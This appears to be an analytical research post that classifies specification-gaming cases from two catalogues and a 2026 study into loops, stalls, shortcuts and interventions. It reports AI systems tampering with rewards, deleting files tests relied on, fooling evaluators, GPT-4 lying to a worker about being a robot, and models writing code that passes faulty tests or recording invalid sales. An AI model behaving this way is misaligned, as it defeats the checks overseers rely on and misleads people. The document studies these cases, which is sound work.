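In the "Gripper" entry, a robot arm was supposed to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the evolutionary algorithm found ways to force the gripper open by hitting the box, which let the arm hold the box firmly. The disabled gripper was a fixed condition of the experiment, so overcoming it counts as an intervention. A coder who treats the gripper as part of the agent's body, and so available for it to use,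 would call this a shortcut and reduce the interventions to nine.

PlayFun, the program that paused Tetris, also played ice hockey. When it was about to lose, it exploited a bug that made an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. In a strategy game with evolved computer players, losing made a player more likely to be eliminated, and several evolved ways to crash the game.

"World Models" is the hardest intervention to classify. Its agent evolved inside a neural network's imitation of a shooting game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from shooting and could extinguish fireballs as they formed. Stopping the monsters from shooting looks like ordinary exploitation of a faulty simulator. Extinguishing the fireballs removes a hazard from the scene, much as the hiders removed the ramps, so the entry counts as an intervention.

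*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Only two of these interventions are clearly reward tampering, or 3% of the 62 entries. Eurisko's rule altered the record that determined its worth, and GenProg's program deleted files that the fitness test depended on. The crashed strategy games are arguable, since a crash may have prevented a loss from counting. The robot hand that blocked the camera is also arguable, because the 2018 paper includes human feedback among the things an agent might interfere with. In most of the others, the agent changed an opponent or the scene and left the scoring alone.

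No entry clearly shows an agent gathering resources to protect its reward. "Superweapons" looks closest, because the ships acquired powerful weapons and attacked players with them. But a networking fault seems to explain the weapons, and the description doesn't mention any reward that the ships were trying to increase or defend.

The organisms that played dead are a better candidate, because their exploit did escalate. The tasks that sped up their replication let them run their code faster, so they gained processing speed as well as numbers. But selection favoured faster replication from the start. The organisms did not obtain a reward and then build up resources to protect it.

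### The shortcuts

Shortcuts account for two-thirds of the list, and about a quarter of them depend on errors in simulated physics. One creature was supposed to stick to a ceiling for as long as possible, and its score was its average height. Instead, it found a bug that snapped it out of bounds. An agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog slipped through the walls of a level to keep moving right, which raised its score.

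In another group, the measurement worked as intended but the designer had chosen the wrong thing to measure. A simulated pancake-making robot maximised the pancake's time off the ground by throwing it as high as possible. A four-legged agent had to carry a ball on its back without dropping it. It let the ball fall into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor. In a football game against only a goalkeeper, the player kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it back in, leaving the goal open.

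Other systems found information that the designers hadn't meant them to use. An image classifier inferred the correct labels from the files' locations on a hard drive. An evolved circuit meant to generate an oscillating signal instead worked as a radio and picked up signals from neighbouring computers. CycleGAN, a network that converts aerial photographs into street maps and back again, hid information in the maps where people could not see it.

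The broad count excludes two shortcuts in which the system may have held still. The "Goal classifiers" robot could have kept its arm in the position that fooled the classifier, and the "Wall Sensor Stack" agent pressed an object against a sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active. An agent that solved either task properly could also have stopped moving at the end, so stillness would not distinguish the exploit from a success.

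A few entries fit the definition of specification gaming poorly. In "Text generator", a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, along with the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural. The model learned to write fluent obscene text because the reversed reward scored such text highly.

### How the share varies by field

The share of entries that loop or stall differs greatly between parts of the list. The groups in this table overlap, since an evolved agent can play an Atari game.

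| Group | Entries | Clear loops and stalls | Broad count | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 11 | 5 (45%) | 11 (100%) | 0 |
| All entries except Atari | 51 | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) | 10 (20%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 29 | 8 (28%) | 16 (55%) | 2 (7%) |
| Evolution | 26 | 2 (8%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| Other systems | 7 | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) | 3 (43%) |
| Credited to Lehman and colleagues | 14 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) | 3 (21%) |
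| All entries credited otherwise | 48 | 10 (21%) | 21 (44%) | 7 (15%) |

All 11 Atari entries are at least borderline loops, and none is an intervention. They make up less than a fifth of the list but almost half of the broad count. Without them, the clear share would fall from 18% to 12%. A catalogue with more Atari experiments would therefore show a higher share of loops, even if agents behaved the same way in each game.

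Only one of the 14 entries credited to Lehman and colleagues is a clear case, which suggests the opposite pattern, but these entries don't cover everything in their paper. Lehman and colleagues also recount both Q\*bert exploits, which the master list credits to other contributors, and five other anecdotes about gaming that the list omits, including the programs that slept forever and the motionless towers.

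The paper's two groups of anecdotes about misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging contain 21 exploits. Four of these (19%) are clear loops or stalls: the empty list, the sleeping programs, the towers and the Q\*bert cliff. That share is almost the same as for the whole master list. The low figure for the 14 credited entries therefore comes largely from which anecdotes people copied and whom they credited.

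Clear cases of looping or stalling are still more common in reinforcement learning entries (28%) than in evolutionary ones (8%). Adding the five omitted anecdotes would raise the evolutionary share to 13% (four of 31), still less than half the share for reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning figure also depends on how contributors divide their findings into entries. Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in five games, but the master list has a row for only one. Giving each game its own row would raise the overall clear share to 15 of 66, or 23%. Excluding Overkill as merely suboptimal would lower it to ten of 61, or 16%. Toromanoff and colleagues also mention agents that learned to do nothing in Tennis, not even serve, because random play loses far more points than it wins. The list has no entry for Tennis and probably shouldn't have one under Krakovna's rule, since refusing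 to serve is only a poor way to play.

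## Why does one exploit loop while another stalls or interferes?

Three of the 62 entries come from one program, PlayFun, and each is counted in a different category: pausing Tetris is a stall, dying to reappear elsewhere in Bubble Bobble is a shortcut, and making an ice hockey opponent vanish is an intervention. Much of the difference probably comes from the games, since the program was the same. Exploits tend to become loops when the environment keeps giving the same reward, stalls when doing nothing is safe, and interventions when the agent can affect something the task depends on.

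### Reward that comes back

The boat race is the clearest example of a loop. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark because they assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. A person would treat those targets as a bonus on top of racing.

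The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle and timed its movement to knock them over just as they came back. It crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues emphasize that the targets reappear. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to make it follow the path, but if the items come back, the agent can collect them forever without moving on. They think the boat probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon, but they cite no run on an altered course. They also call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through its own training software, Universe,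 so it isn't counted in the Atari group.

Enemies can also be a renewable source of reward. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters because kills raised their score. The game's real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface.

Whether circling beats finishing depends on how quickly the reward comes back and how far away the finish is. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, g, for every step of waiting. A reward of R that arrives after n steps is therefore worth R·g^n now. If each lap takes T steps and pays r at its end, endless circling is worth

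r·g^T + r·g^(2T) + r·g^(3T) + … = r·g^T / (1 − g^T).

Suppose g is 0.99, a lap takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, and the finish is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 10. Circling is then worth about 4.5 and finishing about 3.7. After each lap the boat is back where it began and faces the same choice, so if one lap is worth taking, the next is too.

With these figures, circling beats finishing at every discount factor below 1, so impatience doesn't explain the loop, even though discounting shrinks the distant prize. A less patient agent prefers circling because the first reward is only 20 steps away, and a more patient one prefers it because it gives more weight to all the later laps. A discount factor of 0.99 is close to the value that favours finishing most, and even there the prize would have to exceed about 12.3 for finishing to be the better choice.

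More training doesn't necessarily break the cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the true reward, which reflects what the designers intended. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high, but the true reward is always zero because the boat makes no progress and loses the race. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only when it is in that state, so the boat gets no evidence in the lagoon that the points there are misleading.

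That evidence could come from outside the loop. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggest training on demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish the course.

### Paying for approach but not charging for retreat

The boat's targets were part of the game, but the bicycle's loop came from a reward the researchers added. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an agent that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time. They returned the bicycle to the starting point after each fall. To help the agent, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

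Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre the bicycle moves closer to a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 metres closer and the other half takes it 40 metres back, so each lap earns 40 with no net progress. Riding straight at the goal would earn about three times as much per metre, but the reward would stop on arrival, whereas the bicycle can keep earning it by circling.

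The same arithmetic shows that the master list is wrong to describe the bicycle as circling the goal. On a circle centred on the goal, the distance to the goal never changes, so the bicycle would have received no reward for approaching. Randløv and Alstrøm describe circles around the starting point, which do produce reward.

Klassen's (2016) university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each move has a reward of -1. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth -1. The agent can therefore step forward and back forever, gaining 1 per round trip. Without the bonus, it would lose 2 per round trip.

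The remedy is to charge for retreat as much as the reward pays for approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

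F = g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, g is 1 and F is the change in potential. The bicycle gains 40 on the first half of its lap and loses 40 on the second. In Klassen's row, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so the pair yields a net loss of 2, the same as with no bonus.

The factor g makes the rule work with discounting as well. Call the states along a run s0, s1, s2 and so on. The first move adds g·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0). The second adds g·Φ(s2) − Φ(s1), and discounting multiplies this by g, which gives g²·Φ(s2) − g·Φ(s1). The two terms in Φ(s1) cancel. Every later state cancels in the same way except the last one, so after n steps the total extra reward is

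g^n·Φ(sn) − Φ(s0).

The first term shrinks to nothing if the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, and it is zero if the run ends at a goal with a potential of zero. Circling and finishing therefore receive the same total, −Φ(s0), and adding the same amount to every option can't change which is best. A time limit that stops the agent partway leaves a remainder, because the last state may have any potential.

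Ng and colleagues proved that adding this kind of extra reward does not change which policies are optimal. They also showed that any other kind may change the best policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

This guarantee protects the original reward, whether or not that reward was good. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing to circling, which is fair if the original task is to win the race. But OpenAI's agent learned from the game's score, and circling already scored higher than finishing. Adding a potential-based reward would have left the boat circling in its lagoon. To fix the problem, OpenAI would have had to change the existing reward for the targets or make finishing worth more than circling.

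The method may also do little to speed up learning. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only a marginal gain in speed, although the results depended less on how large the designers made the rewards.

### Doing nothing

An agent can stall only if it has an action that changes nothing and carries little penalty. Stalling is most attractive when acting would bring a loss that the agent can put off. Tetris meets both conditions because pausing stops the pieces from falling, and the game can't end until they fall again.

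PlayFun, which Tom Murphy described in a 2013 paper, is a search program rather than a trained agent, so it did not learn to pause through repeated reward. It uses numbers in the game's memory that rose while a person was playing, tries sequences of button presses on a simulated console, and picks those that raise the numbers most. The master list's explanation, that it paused to avoid losing, fits this method. With the stack near the top, letting another piece fall would probably have ended the game, and pausing prevented that.

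A trained agent can have the same incentive to delay a loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 10 counts as about 9 if it comes in ten steps, 3.7 if the agent delays it to 100 steps, and 0.07 at 500 steps. If the agent can pause forever without penalty, the loss counts as zero.

A penalty of 0.1 per step would total about 10 over an endless pause, the same as the penalty for losing at once. But this could produce a different exploit, as with Irpan's agent, which walked out of bounds to escape a stream of penalties.

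The cause of the Go exploit is less clear. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which cites a 2019 talk by a programmer named Chew, the program learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. The program therefore had a null action, but this doesn't explain why it learned to use it. In ordinary Go, two passes in a row end the game, so passing would hasten a loss rather than postpone it. Either the program passed in game after game, or its version of Go let play continue after two passes.

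Perhaps White passes because it usually receives extra points for moving second and so wins if both players pass from the start. This would not explain why Black passes.

GenProg's empty list didn't delay a loss either. So all three stalls had a null action available, but only Tetris clearly involved a loss that the agent could delay.

Actions that keep an agent in its current state may be fairly rare. Everitt and colleagues assume for part of their theory that an agent can always choose to stay where it is, but they say this is typically untrue in practice outside toy problems and bandits (simple problems of repeated choice). Where staying put is possible, it also has to earn reward. They imagine a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can stand still because its reward comes from being in the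 shower, whereas the boat has to keep moving because its reward comes from hitting targets.

If more environments reward events like hits than reward staying in one place, and few let an agent pause without penalty, loops should outnumber stalls. They do in the strict count, but 11 cases are too few to test the explanation, and the many video games in the list could produce the same pattern.

### Something within reach to change

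An intervention needs a weakness in the surroundings and an action that can exploit it. The tic-tac-toe player had both, since its opponents crashed on huge boards and it could name distant squares. If the organisers had rejected distant moves, the weakness would have remained, but the player could not have exploited it. Similarly, the robot arm could move the table only because the simulation allowed the table to slide, and GenProg could delete the answer file only because the programs it altered could access that file.

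None of the 11 Atari entries involves an intervention, which makes sense given what an Atari agent can do. It controls a joystick and a button. It can set off bugs inside the game, as the Q\*bert agent did, but it has no direct access to the record of its score or to other programs on the computer. The entries therefore provide no evidence about whether these agents would have tampered with their scores if they could.

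An action space limits what an agent can do, but even a short list of actions can allow more than a designer expects. The line-following robot's only actions were turning left, turning right and moving forward, yet it learned to go backwards.

PlayFun's results fit this account. The program was about to lose in both Tetris and ice hockey, but only the Tetris exploit was a pause. Most console games have a pause button, so the hockey game probably had one too, in which case the availability of a pause can't be the whole explanation. This is not a controlled comparison, however, because PlayFun measures progress using a different set of memory values in each game, so its objective changed along with the game.

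### How the length of a run changes the best exploit

Even when an agent can do something larger, it may get less reward from doing so if the run is short. Suppose the boat from the earlier calculation has a third option. It can spend 60 steps building something, with no reward, and then it gets a reward of 2 instead of 1 for every lap. The table gives the discounted value of each plan under different time limits, counting only completed laps.

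| Time limit | Finish the race | Circle from the start | Build for 60 steps, then circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 200 steps | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| None | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The rewards and the discount factor are the same in every row. With a limit of 100 steps, the best of the three plans is to finish the race. With 200 steps it is to circle, and with no limit it is to build first. An agent that circles in the 200-step runs would therefore do better, under the same objective, to build first if it had more time. An observer who saw only those runs might miss this, conclude that the agent was content to go in circles, and expect a wireheading agent to be equally harmless.

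In the 200-step run, an agent that could keep track of time would do better to circle five times and then finish, which is worth about 4.2. Endless circling is thus the best choice only when the run has no known end or the agent can't tell how much time is left.

Resets limit exploits because the environment returns to its starting state at the end of each episode, so the agent loses anything it has built. If training counts only the reward within an episode, the agent gets no credit for preparations that would increase reward after the reset. Discounting has a similar but weaker effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, so an agent may ignore a long project even when the episode is long enough to complete it.

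Blocking one exploit can also change the type of the next. Dharna and colleagues report that after researchers stopped agents in StarCraft II from farming an enemy's regenerating shields, agents broke the simulator itself. This kind of training can evidently produce other exploits besides loops.

A loop is equally poor evidence that an agent would have expanded with more freedom. The table assumes that there is something worth building and that the agent knows about it, but a real agent has to discover such an option during training. The Elevator Action agent kept killing the first enemy and never found the better ways to play that its game already offered. With a longer race and more controls, the boat might have found a larger exploit, or it might have stayed in the lagoon.

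## Do newer collections show the same mix?

The main count stops at 2021, and few of its entries involve language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna et al., August 2026) describes 17 exploits, of which three (18%) clearly end in a loop and none in a stall. Loops and stalls together also made up 18% of the older catalogue. However, six of the 17 cases appear in both collections, and one case more or fewer would change the newer share by about six percentage points.

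### How the 17 exploits divide

The collection contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists themselves recounted 16 of these for the first time, and the rest come mostly from papers, interviews and blog posts. Eight anecdotes concern superhuman play or scientific research. The other 18 describe less welcome surprises, which Dharna and colleagues divide into three groups of six: flawed rewards, weaknesses in the environment, and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data such as internet text.

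One of the 18 is not an exploit, because the model did what the researchers asked. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, had to find a sentence about pizza toppings that researchers had planted among unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test.

The table codes the remaining 17 by the same rules as the main count.

| Case | Filed under | What the system did | Category | Borderline | In the 62-entry copy |
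|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Reward | Circled, hitting the same targets | Loop | – | Yes |
| StarCraft shields | Reward | Let enemy shields recover, then attacked again | Loop | – | No |
| Robot hand | Reward | Moved between the camera and the object | Shortcut | – | Yes |
| PAIRED | Reward | Made the task harder for one agent than for its rival | Shortcut | – | No |
| CycleGAN | Reward | Hid information in an intermediate image | Shortcut | – | Yes |
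| Pokémon flowers | Reward | Stayed near animated scenery | Loop | – | No |
| Hide-and-seek | Environment | Removed ramps; ran away endlessly | Intervention | Loop | Yes |
| Humanoid | Environment | Slid along on its hips | Shortcut | – | No |
| World Models | Environment | Stopped monsters from shooting | Intervention | – | Yes |
| StarCraft handover | Environment | Left the area so that the game's own AI took over | Shortcut | Stall | No |
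| Evolved radio | Environment | Picked up signals from nearby computers | Shortcut | – | Yes |
| CAPTCHA | Environment | Lied to a worker who then solved a puzzle for it | Shortcut | – | No |
| Minecraft crafting | Foundation models | Made items appear without crafting them | Shortcut | – | No |
| NetHack hallucination | Foundation models | Hallucinated the character it had to find | Shortcut | – | No |
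| ACES puzzles | Foundation models | Described simple programs as complex ones | Shortcut | – | No |
| Rainbow Teaming | Foundation models | Fooled the model that scored its prompts | Shortcut | – | No |
| Wedding parties | Foundation models | Turned every story into a wedding party | Shortcut | Loop | No |

There are two interventions (12%) and 12 shortcuts (71%). Including the three borderline cases, there are six loops and stalls (35%), compared with 37% in the older catalogue.

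Counting 17 exploits is generous. In the humanoid case, researchers wanted a simulated robot to find as many different gaits as possible, measured by how long each foot touched the ground. They deliberately removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell. The robot then lay down and pushed itself along with its hips, so its feet hardly touched the ground. The researchers had thought such a gait impossible, but it is a fair result of a search for variety.

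The CAPTCHA case is doubtful because people did much of the work. The Alignment Research Center was testing whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had some of the skills needed to copy itself to new computers. A website blocked it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. A researcher suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and operated the browser for the model. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely answered that it had a vision impairment, which the researcher had not suggested. Leaving out both doubtful cases would raise the share of loops to three in 15, or 20%.

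The number of interventions depends more on how the cases are coded. In PAIRED, a training method for robots and other agents, one program sets the difficulty of a task for two others and earns reward when their scores differ. In a test with simulated robots, that program seemed to detect which agent it was facing and applied stronger forces to one than to the other. This is a shortcut because the program was supposed to apply forces, although it did interfere with the weaker agent. Three other cases (the robot hand, the ACES puzzles and Rainbow Teaming) involve misleading an evaluator. Counting those as interventions would bring the total from two to five (29%).

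The World Models case is easier to defend as an intervention because, according to the paper, the agent could see all the hidden states of the neural network that generated its game. This amounted to seeing the game engine's memory, so the agent could look for movements that would change what the engine did next.

### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft loop comes from a set of small battles that researchers built on the strategy game StarCraft II to study cooperation. A separate learning agent controls each unit in an army, and the agents have to coordinate their attacks. To give them frequent feedback, the designers rewarded them for any damage to an enemy's hit points or shield.

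Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing these enemies when they had the chance, and instead let the shields recover, damaged them again, and repeated the cycle.

Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 50 hit points, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing it immediately earns 100. Stripping the shield and letting it recover earns 50 each time, so after three cycles the agents have earned more, and they can still kill the enemy afterwards. As with the bicycle that rode in circles, a penalty for losing progress would remove the incentive to repeat the cycle. If the agents lost 1 for every shield point that grew back, a full cycle would earn nothing.

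The same project produced a case that is harder to classify. The agents learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in opponent program, which fought the battle fairly competently for them. Rewards rose steadily during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The case is a shortcut in the strict count because the agents did not alter the built-in program or disable anything. It is also a borderline stall because, after leaving the area, they scored by letting that program act.

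In the collection, the handover comes after researchers had fixed the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places it in the first experiments, before the agents received any extra rewards for intermediate progress. If he is right about the order, the case is poor evidence that blocking a loop leads agents to attack the simulator.

### Flowers that keep moving

In Pokémon Red, a player may need tens of thousands of actions to reach the first important achievement, so a programmer named Whidden rewarded his agent for seeing new things. His program kept an index of small versions of the screens the agent had already seen. At each step it compared the current screen with the index. If nothing was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the index.

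The reward worked well at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. It then got stuck in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept combining into screens that the index did not contain. Collecting reward there was easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a screen to differ more from earlier ones before it counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

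Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the idea that a curious agent might watch a screen of random static forever. It is a slightly odd loop because no screen earned a reward twice. The number of new screens was finite, though it could have been very large. Ten moving elements with four positions each would allow more than a million combinations, even if many were too similar to count as new.

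The agent may also have been standing still, in which case the rules would make this a stall. Whidden describes the agent as watching the flowers and waves but doesn't say whether it also walked around. The classification doesn't change the combined share, but it does affect the explanation of why stalls are rare, since this environment generated reward without the agent having to do anything. The household robot in the shower was a thought experiment about the same situation, and the Pokémon agent is close to a real example of it.

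### Two agents on the first level of a dungeon

Two groups of agents exploited the dungeon game NetHack in different ways without descending far. Agents almost never complete the game's real task of fetching the amulet, so researchers usually train them on the score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper.

The agents that stayed on the early levels to kill monsters in the 2021 competition were clearly looping. Dharna and colleagues use this case to introduce their section on rewards and don't number it among their 26 anecdotes, so it is not in the count of 17.

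The other group's objective was to find a character called the Oracle somewhere between levels 4 and 9. The researchers used a language model to judge progress in NetHack and created an additional reward from its judgments, a method they called Motif. Their agent was recorded as reaching the Oracle in 40% of runs, which was unprecedented. The researchers found that in those runs the agent stayed on the first level and looked for a monster called a yellow mold. It killed and ate the mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at each step. Often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted it as the Oracle.

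Both groups stayed near the entrance and made no progress in the dungeon, but the camping is a loop and the hallucination is a shortcut. The campers' score grew as long as they kept killing, while Motif's agent completed its task as soon as the Oracle appeared once. An agent has a reason to repeat itself when its objective accumulates, but not when it can satisfy the objective only once.

Adding the campers to the count would give four loops in 18 cases, or 22%, but at least one other case left out of the count would lower the share. A program listed among the scientific successes learned to hold plasma steady in a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The program met its objective in a way nobody wanted, so it is arguably another shortcut. Including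 it as well would make the share four in 19, or 21%.

### Why the loops fall under flawed rewards

All three clear loops are among the six cases filed under flawed rewards, while the six filed under weak environments include none. The contrast in objectives between the two NetHack groups suggests this is because flawed rewards often give credit for something repeatable, such as damage or novelty. In many of the environment cases, the researchers had asked for a result, such as winning a battle or getting past a website's check. A weakness in the environment let the system reach that result in a way they hadn't intended, and it then had nothing more to gain by continuing.

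The numbers are too small to rely on. If three loops fell at random among those 12 cases, all three would land in the reward group about one time in 11. The grouping also depends partly on how people fixed the problem. Dharna and colleagues say they could have filed hide-and-seek under rewards, and would have filed the StarCraft handover there if its researchers had fixed it with a penalty.

The same hide-and-seek case is close to a loop. In this account, the early version of the arena had no boundaries, so hiders picked up a wall at the start of the game and ran backwards behind it forever, always out of sight. The older catalogue describes endless running with a box as rare.

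The older catalogue also contains loops that depended on faults in an environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent relied on a bug to stay in the treasure room, where it kept earning points for gems under the normal scoring rules. A faulty environment can evidently produce a loop when the objective is cumulative.

### How much the two collections confirm each other

*Specification Gaming Examples* and the newer collection share the boat race, the robot hand, CycleGAN, hide-and-seek, World Models and the evolved radio. The newer collection has 11 cases besides these six, and only those 11 can provide new evidence.

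| Group | Cases | Clear loops and stalls | Broad count | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exploits in the newer collection | 17 | 3 (18%) | 6 (35%) | 2 (12%) |
| Without the six shared cases | 11 | 2 (18%) | 4 (36%) | 0 |
| Filed under flawed rewards | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 0 |
| Filed under weak environments | 6 | 0 | 2 (33%) | 2 (33%) |
| Filed under foundation models | 5 | 0 | 1 (20%) | 0 |

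Removing the cases that appear in both collections leaves the proportion of loops almost unchanged, which is mildly reassuring. It also removes both interventions, so the newer collection adds none to those in the older one, unless misleading an evaluator counts as an intervention.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence with only 11 or 17 cases. If the 17 were a random sample of all exploits, a 95% confidence interval for the share of loops would run from about 6% to 41%. They are not a random sample, and people who helped shape the earlier lists also chose these cases. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune led the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, and Victoria Krakovna keeps the master list. All three co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, which they present as a sequel to the paper on digital evolution. If their taste in anecdotes is consistent, the two collections could agree even if exploits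 in general had changed.

The 11 fresh cases aren't fully independent either. Two come from the same StarCraft project, one a clear loop and the other a borderline stall. Leaving that project out would reduce the clear loops to one in nine (11%) and the broad count to two in nine (22%).

### Stories that turn into weddings

Among the language models in the newer collection, the closest example of looping comes from OpenAI. A team under Paul Christiano trained a version of GPT, which continues a piece of text, against a reward model that scored how positive its writing was. The team accidentally trained it for too long, and its continuations led to a wedding party however the story began.

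The model usually changed the subject in a reasonable way, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Janus, who described the model in a 2022 blog post, tried only prompts from a set of fiction, but all of them led to a wedding. Another OpenAI model of the period also tended to settle into fixed patterns, but which ones depended on the prompt.

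Christiano suggested that the reward model judged sentiment poorly and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Dharna and colleagues think this probably happened because the people who ranked example texts for the reward model consistently favoured stories about weddings.

This is a loop only if the repetition occurs within a single story. Any trained system that has learned an exploit repeats it across runs. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block presumably did so in every run without being in a loop. Within a single story, the text moved to a wedding party and apparently stayed there. The anecdote's title calls the parties "inescapable", but the account doesn't describe how the stories continued after reaching one, so the example belongs in the broad count but not the strict one.

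### Other exploits by foundation models

None of the remaining foundation-model cases has a clear cycle. OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent first on videos of people playing and then by rewarding it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory too early, which made the item appear without using any materials. It still received the reward, but it couldn't use a phantom crafting table to make a pickaxe, so it got no further. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck this way, possibly because it had learned more firmly how to make basic tools.

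With this exploit, the agent keeps acting but stops making progress. It would be a loop if the agent kept making phantom items for further reward, but the account includes only that it obtained the reward for crafting. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent good enough to reach the more valuable items would abandon the trick, because it would earn more total reward without it. Greater ability had the opposite effect in NetHack, where the hallucination exploit appeared only when researchers used a stronger exploration method.

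ACES and Rainbow Teaming both used one model to judge what another produced. In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second decided which skills each puzzle required. When the researchers started the system with only three examples, the first model began adding comments that described trivial programs as using advanced skills, and the second model labeled the programs accordingly. The archive filled with puzzles that only seemed varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

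Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. An evaluator scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe, but the search found strange prompts that made the evaluator rate safe answers as unsafe, so the archive included prompts that didn't work. In both systems, the search had to keep moving to new archive entries, which discouraged it from repeating one indefinitely.

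The newer collection has six exploits by systems built on foundation models, counting GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. None of the six is a clear loop, while three of the other 11 cases are. This could easily be luck, since three loops placed at random among the 17 cases would all fall outside those six about a quarter of the time.

The master list itself has gained entries about language models since 2021. Two of them concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, it repeatedly tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future and that the second *Avatar* film had not come out. In the other, it threatened Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, and then deleted its messages. Neither description mentions an objective the chatbot was satisfying. The argument over the date is repetitive, but a loop requires some reward for continuing. Under the coding rules both entries would be shortcuts,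 though a strict compiler might reject them altogether. Two entries are also too few to show how the later part of the list divides.

### Tests that fix the exploit in advance

Controlled tests can measure how often language models exploit a task, but their designers choose which exploits are possible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to test models that work through intermediate steps before answering. Each setting has one exploit, which the researchers know in advance.

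| Setting | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Offers hostile customers the link for rating the service less often | Give every customer the link |
| Data entry | Invents an answer to a task whose description is missing | Omit the answer or report the problem |
| Email assistant | Tells the user to ignore an email about a better assistant | Treat the email like similar ones |
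| Sales | Records an invalid sale to reach a quota | Record valid sales only |
| Coding, easy problems | Writes code that passes an incorrect test | Solve the problem properly or give up |
| Coding, hard problems | Writes code that passes an incorrect test | Solve the problem properly or give up |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picks a wrong answer that will score well | Pick the correct answer |
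| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picks a harmful action that brings high reward | Pick the harmless action |

Under the coding rules, these are all shortcuts. The customer service and email exploits could also count as stalls, since the model gains by withholding something. No setting lets a model collect the same reward repeatedly, so none could produce a loop like the boat's.

In half of the settings, a model that behaves as intended leaves an answer blank, misses its quota or gives up on a faulty coding problem, while a model that games the task produces something false. In Tetris, by contrast, the exploit was to pause the game, so inactivity alone does not show that a model is gaming its task.

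Every leading model in the study exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

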